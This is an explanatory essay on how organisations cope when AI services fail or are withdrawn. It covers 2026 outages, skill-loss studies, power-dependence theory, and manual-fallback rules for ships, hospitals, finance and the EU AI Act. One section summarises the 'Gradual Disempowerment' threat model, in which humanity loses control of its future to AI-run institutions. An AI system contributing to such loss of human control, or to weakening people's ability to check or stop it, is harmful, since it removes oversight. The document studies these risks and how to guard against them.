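Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, began investigating a fault at 11:49 UTC on Monday 2 March and declared it resolved at 15:47, almost four hours later. *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), a log on Anthropic's public status page, lists the affected services as the Claude website, the programming tool Claude Code, a version for government and the API, which connects other companies' software to the model. Two more Anthropic logs, both titled *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), record faults from 14:35 to 15:50 and from 16:50 to 17:55. Customers had about five hours of trouble within a six-hour period, which covered the afternoon in Europe and the morning on the American east coast. Errors returned at 03:15 the next day, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude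 code* (2026).

The logs confirm the outage but do not record how many people lost access, in which countries, or what those people did instead. The logs also show how hard it can be to decide when to start manual work. At 12:21 Anthropic wrote that the API was working as intended, and at 13:37 it wrote that some of the API's functions were not. In the 76 minutes between these two statements, a company whose software relied on those functions had reason to look for the fault in its own systems.

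Most office workers probably waited, which is often sensible. Suppose a task takes *a* hours with AI and *m* hours by hand, and the outage has *r* hours left to run. Waiting finishes the task sooner whenever

r + a < m.

If a market summary takes six hours by hand and one hour with AI, an analyst who does other work during a four-hour outage and then uses AI will finish the summary an hour sooner than one who starts by hand immediately. The slower people have become at manual work, the more time they save by waiting, so short outages provide little evidence of what staff could do in a long one. The analyst also has to guess how long the repair will take, since none of Anthropic's updates that day included an estimated repair time.

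### Three services on one morning

Switching to another supplier, the other obvious response, was unreliable on 3 September 2026, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had faults. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Service | Time of the fault (UTC) | Explanation from the company |
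|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 16:16 | An unspecified infrastructure fault |
| Grok | From 13:30; some services for about three and a half hours | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error |

All three services therefore had faults at the same time for at least half an hour. The failures were partial, and some requests still got through. People also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm a fault. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

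CircleID reports that nobody has shown a shared cause for the failures of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two. OpenAI did not mention extra traffic in its explanation, though people leaving Claude and Grok could have overloaded ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to companies that rent computing power from it in Memphis, but did not name them.

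The number of complaints gives only a rough idea of who was affected, because people can notice a fault without losing any work. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counted over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. Some people also used Claude or ChatGPT without having chosen either, through products built on them. The programming tool Cursor, which runs on other companies' models, announced that part of its service had stopped because those models had failed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *海外三大AI模型集体宕机近4小时* (2026). The same article reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu posted "We are still up" and offered free use of one of its models at night. Zhipu evidently expected some people to switch, but there are no figures on how many did.

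### Two models withdrawn by government order

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. The US government had imposed export controls on them, citing national security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's log for 3 September, lists newer versions of both among the models that failed that day, so those versions were in service by then.

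Customers could not count on the models coming back, but the order named only two models, so most customers could presumably switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. They would still have had to check that their instructions worked on the replacement. There is no good public account of how long this took or whether anyone went back to manual work in the meantime.

### How people work when they lose AI

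In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked frequent users of AI in South Korea to give it up for four working days and keep a diary. They analysed the diaries of ten people: six students, a junior developer, an English teacher, a content creator and a DJ.

The participants mostly got through the four days by doing less. They postponed some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower quality. One graduate student stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Several had forgotten how to search the web efficiently and underestimated how long tasks would take, so the teacher had to rearrange a schedule and work overtime. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had avoided for fear of being a nuisance, and two found this more useful than asking AI.

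Participants had no manual method for a few tasks. One student had never written code without ChatGPT and would have refused to take part if a programming assignment had been due that week. The junior developer admitted being unable to find a bug. Oh and colleagues see these gaps mainly as signs that people had rearranged their work around AI rather than lost skill, though both can be true of the same person. The ten participants were heavy users and cannot represent office workers in general. They also knew when AI would come back, which made it easy to postpone work.

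The largest test came in spring 2023, when a regulator's order cut off Italians' access to ChatGPT. Researchers followed programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later paper, summarises their finding that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' output in the short period studied. It treats this as evidence about ChatGPT in particular, not coding assistants in general. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, gives the sample as 36,000 GitHub users and adds that experienced developers were slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

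That is reassuring about 2023, but ChatGPT was only a few months old, so programmers had had little time to lose skills or reorganise their work around it. Some could probably bypass the ban or use another tool. The same ban today would take far more capable systems away from people who have relied on AI for years.

AI can also teach people things they remember when the service stops. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), found that call-centre staff still worked faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. The assistant suggested replies to customers, and staff could remember the good ones and reuse them. A programmer who pastes in AI-written code without reading it has less to remember.

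### The trial with 52 programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), working with Anthropic, ran the clearest experiment on this. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they recruited 52 people who had programmed in Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

Everyone first did a short warm-up without AI, then had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. For the programs, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

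In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group using AI scored 50 percent on average and the group without it scored 67 percent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, though four people without AI ran out of time on the second program and nobody with AI did.

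The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI made more mistakes while programming and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how Trio fails. Checking an AI system's code also requires skill at finding errors.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
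|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the twelve in the other rows about 69 percent, roughly the same as the people who had no AI. Asking for explanations may remove the harm, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may already have been stronger programmers.

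The trial is evidence of never-skilling, not deskilling, because the participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose. To measure deskilling, the researchers would have needed to test people on something they already did well, give them AI for months and test them again without it. Experience did not prevent never-skilling. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. A software team could therefore have senior staff who know the company's older systems thoroughly but cannot repair the newest one, because AI wrote it.

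Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the study does not settle whether the score predicts longer-term skill. Someone who uses Trio every week may catch up. However, the assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and Anthropic expects a larger effect from tools that write and test whole programs with little human involvement.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access. The same review reports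 a set of trials with 1,222 people in which AI help reduced later unaided performance, especially among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that none of this yet establishes a lasting loss of skill.

In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. An employer that runs a withdrawal drill just by asking staff to work without AI for a day may end up measuring the work of people who are still using it.

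There is only indirect evidence on whether engineers lose existing skills. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 158 professional software engineers and, six months later, 101. Eighty-two percent said they spent less time writing code, and their work had shifted towards directing and checking AI. Engineers who rarely write code may get worse at it, as pilots did at navigating without the computer, but Vella and Blincoe did not test the engineers' coding skills.

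### Whether adopters keep a fallback

There appears to be no good independent survey of how many companies have a procedure for working without AI, or how many have tried it. Asking companies whether they have a continuity plan would not help much, because a company could truthfully say yes if its plan was to switch to another AI supplier.

The evidence on staffing is better, though it was collected for other purposes. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the fall. Training for beginners has shrunk too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites Momentum Learning, a coding school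 that closed in April 2024 and blamed AI's effect on entry-level jobs.

*Vibe Coding* argues that organisations which stop hiring junior developers today will have no senior ones in five to ten years, but this is too strong for a single company. If 8 percent of its senior developers leave each year and it replaces none of them, it still has about 66 percent after five years and 43 percent after ten. It can also recruit experienced developers from competitors, unless they have stopped training beginners too. The senior developers who remain may have spent those ten years supervising AI instead of writing code themselves.

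Employers that do hire beginners could test them without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users with practice habits that the study associates with AI use tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users who had qualified for major contests where AI is banned, probably because those contests select people who learned from AI rather than letting it do the work for them.

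Some companies have cut jobs because of AI and then reversed the decision. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing a telephone bot, then withdrew them and admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant. The bank's union said calls had been increasing.

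Both companies rehired while their AI was still working, so these cases show that cuts can go too far even without an outage, but not how either company would cope with one. Rehiring is too slow to help in an outage, though it might help after a service is permanently withdrawn. Most figures on how often companies regret such cuts come from businesses with a commercial interest in the subject. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which makes workforce planning software, just over half of the business leaders who had made people redundant because of AI said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. Companies buy Orgvue's software to avoid that mistake, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

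### Emerson's account of dependence

An organisation that cannot work without its AI system also has less freedom to turn it off. The American sociologist Richard Emerson described the general mechanism in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Emerson argued that A depends on B more when A cares more about something B controls, and less when A can get it elsewhere. As a rough formula,

dependence of A on B = what A has at stake / A's alternatives to B.

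Emerson did not propose units for these quantities, so the formula shows only whether each one increases or decreases dependence. In the second step, he sets B's power over A equal to A's dependence on B. This power is the amount of resistance B could overcome if it made a demand, and it exists even if B never uses it.

If a supplier earns most of its income from a customer that depends on it, each has power over the other. Emerson described four ways to correct an imbalance of power, which apply readily to a company and its AI supplier. The company can keep AI out of its most important work, so that it has less at stake. It can find alternatives to the supplier. It can make itself more valuable to the supplier, for example by becoming a large account. Or it can join with other customers so that the supplier has nobody else to sell to.

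Manual work and a second AI supplier are both alternatives in the lower half of the formula, but they protect against different things. A second supplier helps in a dispute with the first, but not if the company needs to stop using AI altogether.

### The price of saying no

Coverage, the share of normal work that staff can do without the system, gives a rough price for refusing a supplier's terms. Let v be the value of a day's work, C the coverage and T the number of days until a replacement system is ready. A company that refuses the terms and loses the service then gives up about

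v × (1 − C) × T.

An invented company has €100,000 of work a day and needs 60 days to replace its AI supplier. If its staff can cover 10 percent of the work by hand, refusing the supplier's new terms costs €5.4 million. If they can cover 60 percent, refusing costs €2.4 million. At the lower coverage, the supplier could therefore impose an additional €3 million in price rises or worse conditions before leaving became cheaper. Having a replacement ready sooner also lowers the cost of refusing, because staff have fewer days to cover.

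A similar calculation applies to stopping a faulty system. Suppose the fault does H worth of harm a day. Stopping pays when

H > v × (1 − C),

which means harm of more than €90,000 a day at the first company and €40,000 at the second. A fault that costs customers €60,000 a day would lead the second company to stop the system and the first to keep it running. Managers are rarely sure that a fault is real. If they think the chance is one in two, the harm has to be twice as large before stopping looks worthwhile, so the company with low coverage will tend to wait for proof. These sums leave out mistakes in the manual work and harm to people outside the company, which managers may ignore and which would often be reasons to stop sooner.

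Replacing an AI supplier can take a long time even for a powerful customer such as the US Department of Defense, which ran Anthropic's Claude on classified systems. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By early June 2026 officials were testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Later that month parts of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the department, lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026).

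In mid-September the department was still preparing to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, a migration that Vincent (2026) calls fast-tracked in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting later that month, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department had money, legal authority and at least three other suppliers, yet it relied for more than three months on a company it had officially called a risk. A small firm with one supplier and no manual method would find it much harder to leave.

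The dispute also shows power running the other way. Anthropic could hold to its terms partly because it had other customers. The department's alternatives were all AI models, so they would let it leave Anthropic but not help it work without AI.

### The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), apply a similar idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People can influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also influence them by being needed, because a government that treats its people badly enough loses their work and cooperation.

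AI could make people less necessary in the economy, politics and culture. Companies and states that replaced people with cheaper and faster AI would outcompete those that did not, so few could hold back without falling behind. As human work became less important, these institutions could become less responsive to what people want. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people's influence in the others, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn set the rules for the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling or any sudden catastrophe.

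In Emerson's terms, people would become more dependent on AI-run institutions as those institutions became less dependent on them. A society with reversion capacity can still do essential work by hand, so it has an alternative to those institutions, and its people still have labour they can withhold. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe also discourages companies from keeping this capacity, because paying for idle skills gives a company higher costs than competitors that don't.

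One objection is that people do not need to work to have power. Most pensioners have left work, but they still vote, own property and influence governments effectively. If the law continues to protect ownership and voting, people could live on the income from AI and instruct it through elections and shareholdings. The reply is that pensioners live in societies where other people still do the work and staff the courts, police and army. Nobody knows how well property and voting rights would hold if AI did most of that work too, but they would not disappear automatically. Norway has stayed democratic although its government draws a large income from oil, which needs relatively few workers. Because Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, its example suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change, but not that they would develop after one.

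Another objection is that AI systems could strengthen human influence if they reliably did what their users wanted. A citizen with a capable assistant could read a draft law, compare candidates and challenge an official decision more easily than today. This answers much of the argument if everyone has such an assistant, but the objection is weaker if each system does what the company or agency that owns it wants, because competition could still push those owners towards results that few people want.

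Depending on a technology may not mean losing power to it. Rich countries could not feed their people for long without electricity, but electricity does not want anything from them. Emerson's theory is about people and groups that want something from each other, so with an ordinary tool it applies to the owners, not the tool. AI is a harder case because organisations also use it to make decisions, including decisions about other systems. A power company's managers can decide to shut down a turbine without needing the turbine to make that decision. If they use AI to judge whether the AI system is faulty, they need someone who can still check the answer without it.

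## Rules that already require practice without the automatic system

Competition discourages a company from paying for skills it rarely uses, but a law can make every competitor pay for them. Shipping law has for decades required crews to practise emergency steering at least every three months. US hospitals must have a written plan in case they lose their computer records, and financial firms in Britain and the European Union must test whether they can keep their most important services going. The EU's AI Act will require that people can stop a high-risk AI system, but not that they can do the work once it is off.

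A rule can require a document, a drill or a measurement of performance. A document proves only that somebody has written a plan, and a drill shows that some staff have tried the task. Estimating coverage requires a measurement, such as the number of cases staff complete correctly in an hour.

| Rule | Document | Drill | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS convention (ships) | Posted instructions and a log of drills | Emergency steering every three months | None for steering |
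| HIPAA security rule (US hospitals) | Emergency plan for electronic records | A hospital can justify not testing the plan | None |
| Medicare conditions (US hospitals) | General emergency plan | Two exercises a year, on an emergency the hospital chooses | No fixed standard |
| UK resilience rules (finance) | Map of services and a self-assessment | Scenario tests, which may be on paper | Time limits that each firm sets itself |
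| EU resilience act (finance) | Continuity and exit plans | Tests at least once a year | Recovery times that each firm sets itself |
| EU AI Act | Instructions for human oversight | None | None for work without the system |

### Steering drills at sea

SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, requires that a ship's crew be able to take over steering from the autopilot immediately in heavy traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous conditions, with a qualified helmsperson ready to do it. The crew must also test the manual steering after using the autopilot for a long time. The test resembles Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of hands-on control in every shift, but it checks the equipment and doesn't require a minimum amount of practice.

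The other kind is emergency steering, for when the controls on the bridge no longer work. Under the English text of the convention published by the Danish Maritime Authority, crew members must practise controlling the rudder from the steering machinery compartment every three months. They cannot see where the ship is heading from there, so they must also practise taking orders from the bridge. If the steering has an alternative power supply, the drill must include using it. The ship must display simple instructions for changing over, every officer who operates the steering must know the procedure, and the crew must record the date and details of each drill.

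The US regulation *Tests before entering or getting underway* (eCFR) also requires a ship to hold the drill within 48 hours before entering US waters, unless it already holds and logs the drill every three months.

Inspectors in port usually start with the log. *Guidance on Procedures for Operational Controls* instructs inspectors for the Paris MoU, a group of mainly European countries that jointly check foreign ships. An initial inspection never includes a drill, but if the log shows that the crew has missed drills, or crew members cannot explain their emergency duties, the inspector has grounds for a closer inspection and can ask to see a drill. The inspector and the ship's master plan the scenario together, and the crew know that a drill is coming but not what it will involve.

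In a steering drill, the crew must demonstrate the three tasks that SOLAS lists. The inspector does not expect them to work at the speed of a real emergency, and the guidance calls judging whether a drill is good enough "highly subjective". An inspector can ask for a repeat, or detain the ship if the drill goes very badly. The guidance gives no benchmark times for steering drills, although it does for lifeboat drills, such as five minutes for two people to prepare a lifeboat for boarding.

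Insurance Journal (2025) describes an accident in which a ship's chief officer pressed the same button several times to regain the main steering. After about a minute the master used the emergency override, which worked, but the ship could no longer turn far enough to avoid a collision. Investigators found that the slow switch to emergency steering had contributed to the accident. A crew could pass a three-monthly drill and still take a minute to decide that they needed the override.

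### A ship whose crew did not know the backup

On the night of 23 July 2025, the Australian cargo ship *Matthew Flinders III* was on autopilot in Bass Strait when both its rudders swung hard to port and stayed there. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Steering failure involving Matthew Flinders III* (2026) attributes the failure to a loose arm on the sensor that measured the rudder's angle. The sensor's reading had frozen, so the autopilot kept turning the rudders. The normal hand steering depended on the same sensor and failed as well.

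The engineer started the emergency hydraulic pump, which made no difference because the hydraulics were not at fault. The ship had three toggle switches on the bridge that moved the rudders without using the sensor. The engineer, who was in the engine room, switched control to them, but the master, who was alone on the bridge, did not know how to use them. The engineer reported telling the bridge about the change, but the master did not remember being told. The crew eventually disconnected the steering gear, centred the rudders with a chain hoist and steered roughly by running the two propellers at different speeds. They found the loose arm eight and a half hours after the failure.

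The ship was too small for many SOLAS requirements to apply, but Australian rules required the same three-monthly drill. The last recorded drill was almost nine months earlier, before the master joined. The crew had done it along with eight other drills while the ship was in port. The master at the time had walked them around and explained the emergency equipment, but there is no record that anyone switched on the backup controls. The toggles had no labels, and the instructions that should have been on the bridge were missing.

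The company's managers, like the master, thought "emergency steering" meant the backup pump. Even if the crew had drilled every three months, they might have practised only with the pump, and the log would still have looked in order. A drill that followed the rule fully would probably have helped, because the crew would have practised controlling the rudders from the engine room. The ATSB concluded that the gaps in training and drills had likely contributed to the wrong response.

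That is an investigator's judgement about one ship. *Vessel Loses Steering, Causes $6M in Damages*, a notice from the US accident investigators (NTSB) about another steering failure, recommends drills based on specific failures to keep crews proficient, but it does not compare crews that hold them with crews that don't. Garcia and Dugan (2025), in *An investigation of ship steering gear direct and root causes*, found that many accident reports on steering failures do not identify a cause, which makes it hard to spot trends or recommend better training. No study appears to measure whether the three-monthly drill makes crews faster or prevents accidents.

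### What US hospitals must plan and practise

The HIPAA security rule, which protects electronic health information in the United States, requires hospitals to have a contingency plan. The plan must cover backups, the recovery of lost data and work in "emergency mode". According to the text reproduced in TIBCO's *164.308(a)(7) Contingency Plan* and to HHS (2018), the US health department, emergency mode concerns the processes that protect the security of electronic health information. This is narrower than a duty to keep treating patients. A hospital could keep its records secure during an outage, as the rule requires, and still not have enough paper charts for its wards.

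The rule is also less strict about testing than about planning. University at Buffalo's *Contingency Plan Testing and Revision Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* notes that testing is an "addressable" requirement. A hospital must test its plan if doing so is reasonable in its circumstances. Otherwise it must record why not, and use an equivalent measure if there is a reasonable one.

In a 2016 survey by HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, almost all hospitals reported having a written plan for losing their electronic records. About two-thirds reported that their plan covered all four HIPAA requirements in the survey, including procedures for testing and revising the plan. The inspector general's staff visited only six hospitals, so most of the results are self-reported. The survey did not measure how many patients a ward could treat on paper.

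Another set of federal rules requires hospitals to run two emergency exercises a year to receive payment for Medicare patients. Staff must carry out the response in at least one exercise, while the other can be a discussion around a table. Accreditation bodies such as the Joint Commission check whether hospitals meet these conditions. But each hospital chooses its scenarios based on its own risks, so it can meet the requirement by practising for a flood and a bus crash, without ever switching off its records system.

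Even a hospital that chooses a computer outage as the scenario for its required exercise will probably practise for only a few hours, which does not test whether staff could work on paper for the weeks that a cyberattack can disrupt systems. Nobody appears to have shown that the required exercises improve care in a real outage.

In January 2025 the health department proposed a stricter HIPAA rule. It would require hospitals to have written procedures for restoring certain systems and data within 72 hours, and would make most of the addressable requirements compulsory. In November 2025, Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) still listed May 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. The government has since classed the proposal as a long-term action and moved the date to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*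 (2026). Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027* (2026) adds that the new date is only an estimate, that the department has not explained the delay, and that the existing rule stays in force.

The 72-hour limit would at least give hospitals a measurable target. But the target would apply to how quickly technicians restore the computers, and a hospital that met it could still have to treat patients without them for up to three days.

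### Time limits for banks and insurers

British financial regulators require a firm to identify the important business services it provides to customers, such as making payments, and to set an impact tolerance for each (the longest disruption it may allow before harm becomes intolerable). The firm then maps the people, technology and suppliers behind each service and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, as set out in the Financial Conduct Authority's review *CrowdStrike outage*. They must also have made the investments needed to do so consistently, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes insights on operational resilience after CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

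This comes closer to measured performance than the rules for ships or hospitals, because a firm that takes three days to resume a service with a two-day limit has clearly failed. However, the firm chooses the limit and the scenarios, though its regulator can challenge them. The firm can also choose whether to test on paper, in a simulation or on live systems.

The rules do not specify how the firm should keep within its limit. Suppose an insurer allows itself two days of disruption in paying urgent claims. It could meet that limit by restoring its software in 30 hours, or by having staff pay the urgent claims by hand while the software stays off for a week. An insurer that plans to restore its software could pass its tests every year without learning how many claims its staff can pay manually. If a real repair took four days, the insurer would not know from those tests how to pay customers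 on the third day.

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to test their technology continuity and recovery plans at least once a year. The scenarios must include cyberattacks and a switch from the main systems to the backups. Firms that regulators select, generally the more important ones, must also undergo controlled attacks on their live systems at least every three years. These are demanding tests of whether the technology and security staff can cope, but a firm can pass all of them without any of its claims handlers or loan officers doing their work by hand.

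DORA also requires firms to have an exit plan for technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. The plan must let the firm leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming the quality of its service to clients. It must name alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The firm must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

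An exit plan would be useful if an AI company withdrew a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But a bank could probably satisfy DORA by arranging to use a competitor's model, which would not help if it had to stop using AI altogether.

### What the FCA learned from the CrowdStrike outage

When the July 2024 outage happened, eight months before the British deadline, firms had already had to identify their important services and set limits. The FCA spoke to firms during and after the outage. The effects varied between firms, but no part of the industry suffered more than the others, and there was little harm to consumers.

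Firms that had mapped their services and suppliers knew sooner what the outage affected and could decide which services to restore first. Firms that had tested severe scenarios, including the failure of several services together, also benefited. Some regulated firms supplied services to others, which spread the disruption. Firms considered running some of their systems on a different operating system, a protection Delta had lacked, so that one fault could not disable everything.

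The FCA recommended that firms test software updates before installing them, release them to groups of users in stages, and review suppliers' continuity arrangements and exit plans. Firms themselves saw the need to keep contact details available offline, one of the few lessons that would directly help people working without their computers. The review does not cover whether staff processed any payments or claims by hand, or how many.

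The review is favourable to the rules, but it is weak evidence that they work. It gives no separate figures for prepared and unprepared firms, and a firm that maps its suppliers carefully may also have better technology and managers. The FCA was assessing the benefits of its own rules, and the firms were describing their conduct to a regulator that can penalise them. Consumers might also have suffered little harm simply because CrowdStrike issued a fix within hours. The FCA is well placed to run a stronger test, which would compare how long each firm's services were down with the quality of its earlier scenario tests.

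### Stopping an AI system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain products and AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people in charge of it can understand its limits and notice when something is wrong. They must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). They should also be aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems.

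None of this applies yet. The Act's first high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amending law, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

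The same law relaxed a training duty that had required companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Companies now have to take measures to support its development. Under either version, staff would mainly learn to use AI sensibly, which is different from staying able to do the task without it.

### Whether the work has to continue

Several other articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, deal with failure or withdrawal, but none requires an organisation to carry on the work without its AI system. Article 15 allows suppliers to make a system more robust through backup or fail-safe plans, but these are optional and concern the system itself. Article 20 requires a supplier that believes its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary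 competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk.

The amendments do not seem to have changed this. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises them as postponing the high-risk duties, banning AI that produces certain sexual images, and simplifying paperwork for smaller companies.

The Act can therefore oblige an organisation to stop using AI without having obliged it to prepare for that. For example, a benefits office might receive 1,000 applications a day and use AI to assess them. If the office switches the AI off, it complies with the duty to stop, and the system is in a safe state as soon as it stops issuing decisions. But if staff can assess only 400 applications a day by hand, the backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 12,000 after 20 working days, leaving thousands of people waiting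 for money. Managers would know this beforehand, which would give them a reason to doubt that a risk was serious enough to require suspension.

The AI Act requires a stop button for cases where a working system has to stay switched off because its decisions are wrong, and the continuity duties in other laws offer less protection in that situation. One could argue that the Act is the wrong place for a continuity duty, because it regulates the risks that AI systems create, and the damage from losing a service is much the same whatever software ran it. Other laws do cover some organisations. A bank that uses AI has to follow DORA, and the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires business continuity measures such as backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. But an organisation can meet most of these duties by restoring a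 system.

Technical standards could still fill the gap, because a company that follows the official ones can presume it complies with the Act. According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management for AI suppliers, and were still developing the others.

No guidance from 2026 appears to call on AI users in general to show that they can work without it. In the United States, the standards agency NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It calls for contingency processes in case a high-risk AI system from an outside supplier fails, but it does not specify how much work staff should be able to handle. CISA's 2026 CI Fortify guidance does call for practice in manual work, but it is also voluntary and covers only critical infrastructure, so it would not apply to an employer's use of AI to screen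 job applicants.

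## How to audit an organisation's ability to work without AI

An organisation can measure for itself how much work its staff could do if AI stopped, which none of the legal tests for ships, hospitals or banks measures. It has to count the people who can do the work, test how fast and accurately they do it unaided, and then switch the AI off for a while. The audit should produce four figures: coverage, endurance, the error rate and the time needed to catch up afterwards. These figures will be rough, and one person's skill can decline a long way before anyone could detect it from ordinary work.

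Several authors have proposed parts of an audit of how well an organisation can work without AI. Nobody appears to have checked whether organisations that do well in such an audit cope better in a real outage.

### List the work that depends on AI

The audit starts with a list of the organisation's services and the AI that each one uses. Managers may not know about all of this AI. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that it often comes as part of a purchased product or is added to a workflow by a small team, and nobody enters it in the central register. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* recommends that each critical workflow have an "AI bill of materials" listing the models, versions, data sources and tools it relies on. It also recommends contracts that require suppliers to announce changes to their models.

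The auditor should then group the services by what they share. Suppose a hospital imaging department uses one product to draft scan reports, another to book appointments and a third to transcribe doctors' notes. Each product comes from a different company, but all three products run on the same AI model, so one fault can stop them all at once. Shelby describes a similar case at a financial firm and advises assessing the model's supplier as a whole, because no single use looks critical.

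People can be a shared dependency too. If the department's plan relies on the same six clerks to take over both booking and transcription, it counts them twice. To look for dependencies missing from the list, technicians can block the supplier's servers for an hour at a quiet time and note what stops working.

The list must be short enough that managers can set a limit for each service and test it. In *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services*, the Prudential Regulation Authority likewise expects a relatively short list from British banks and insurers.

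### Set the minimum service and the longest tolerable outage

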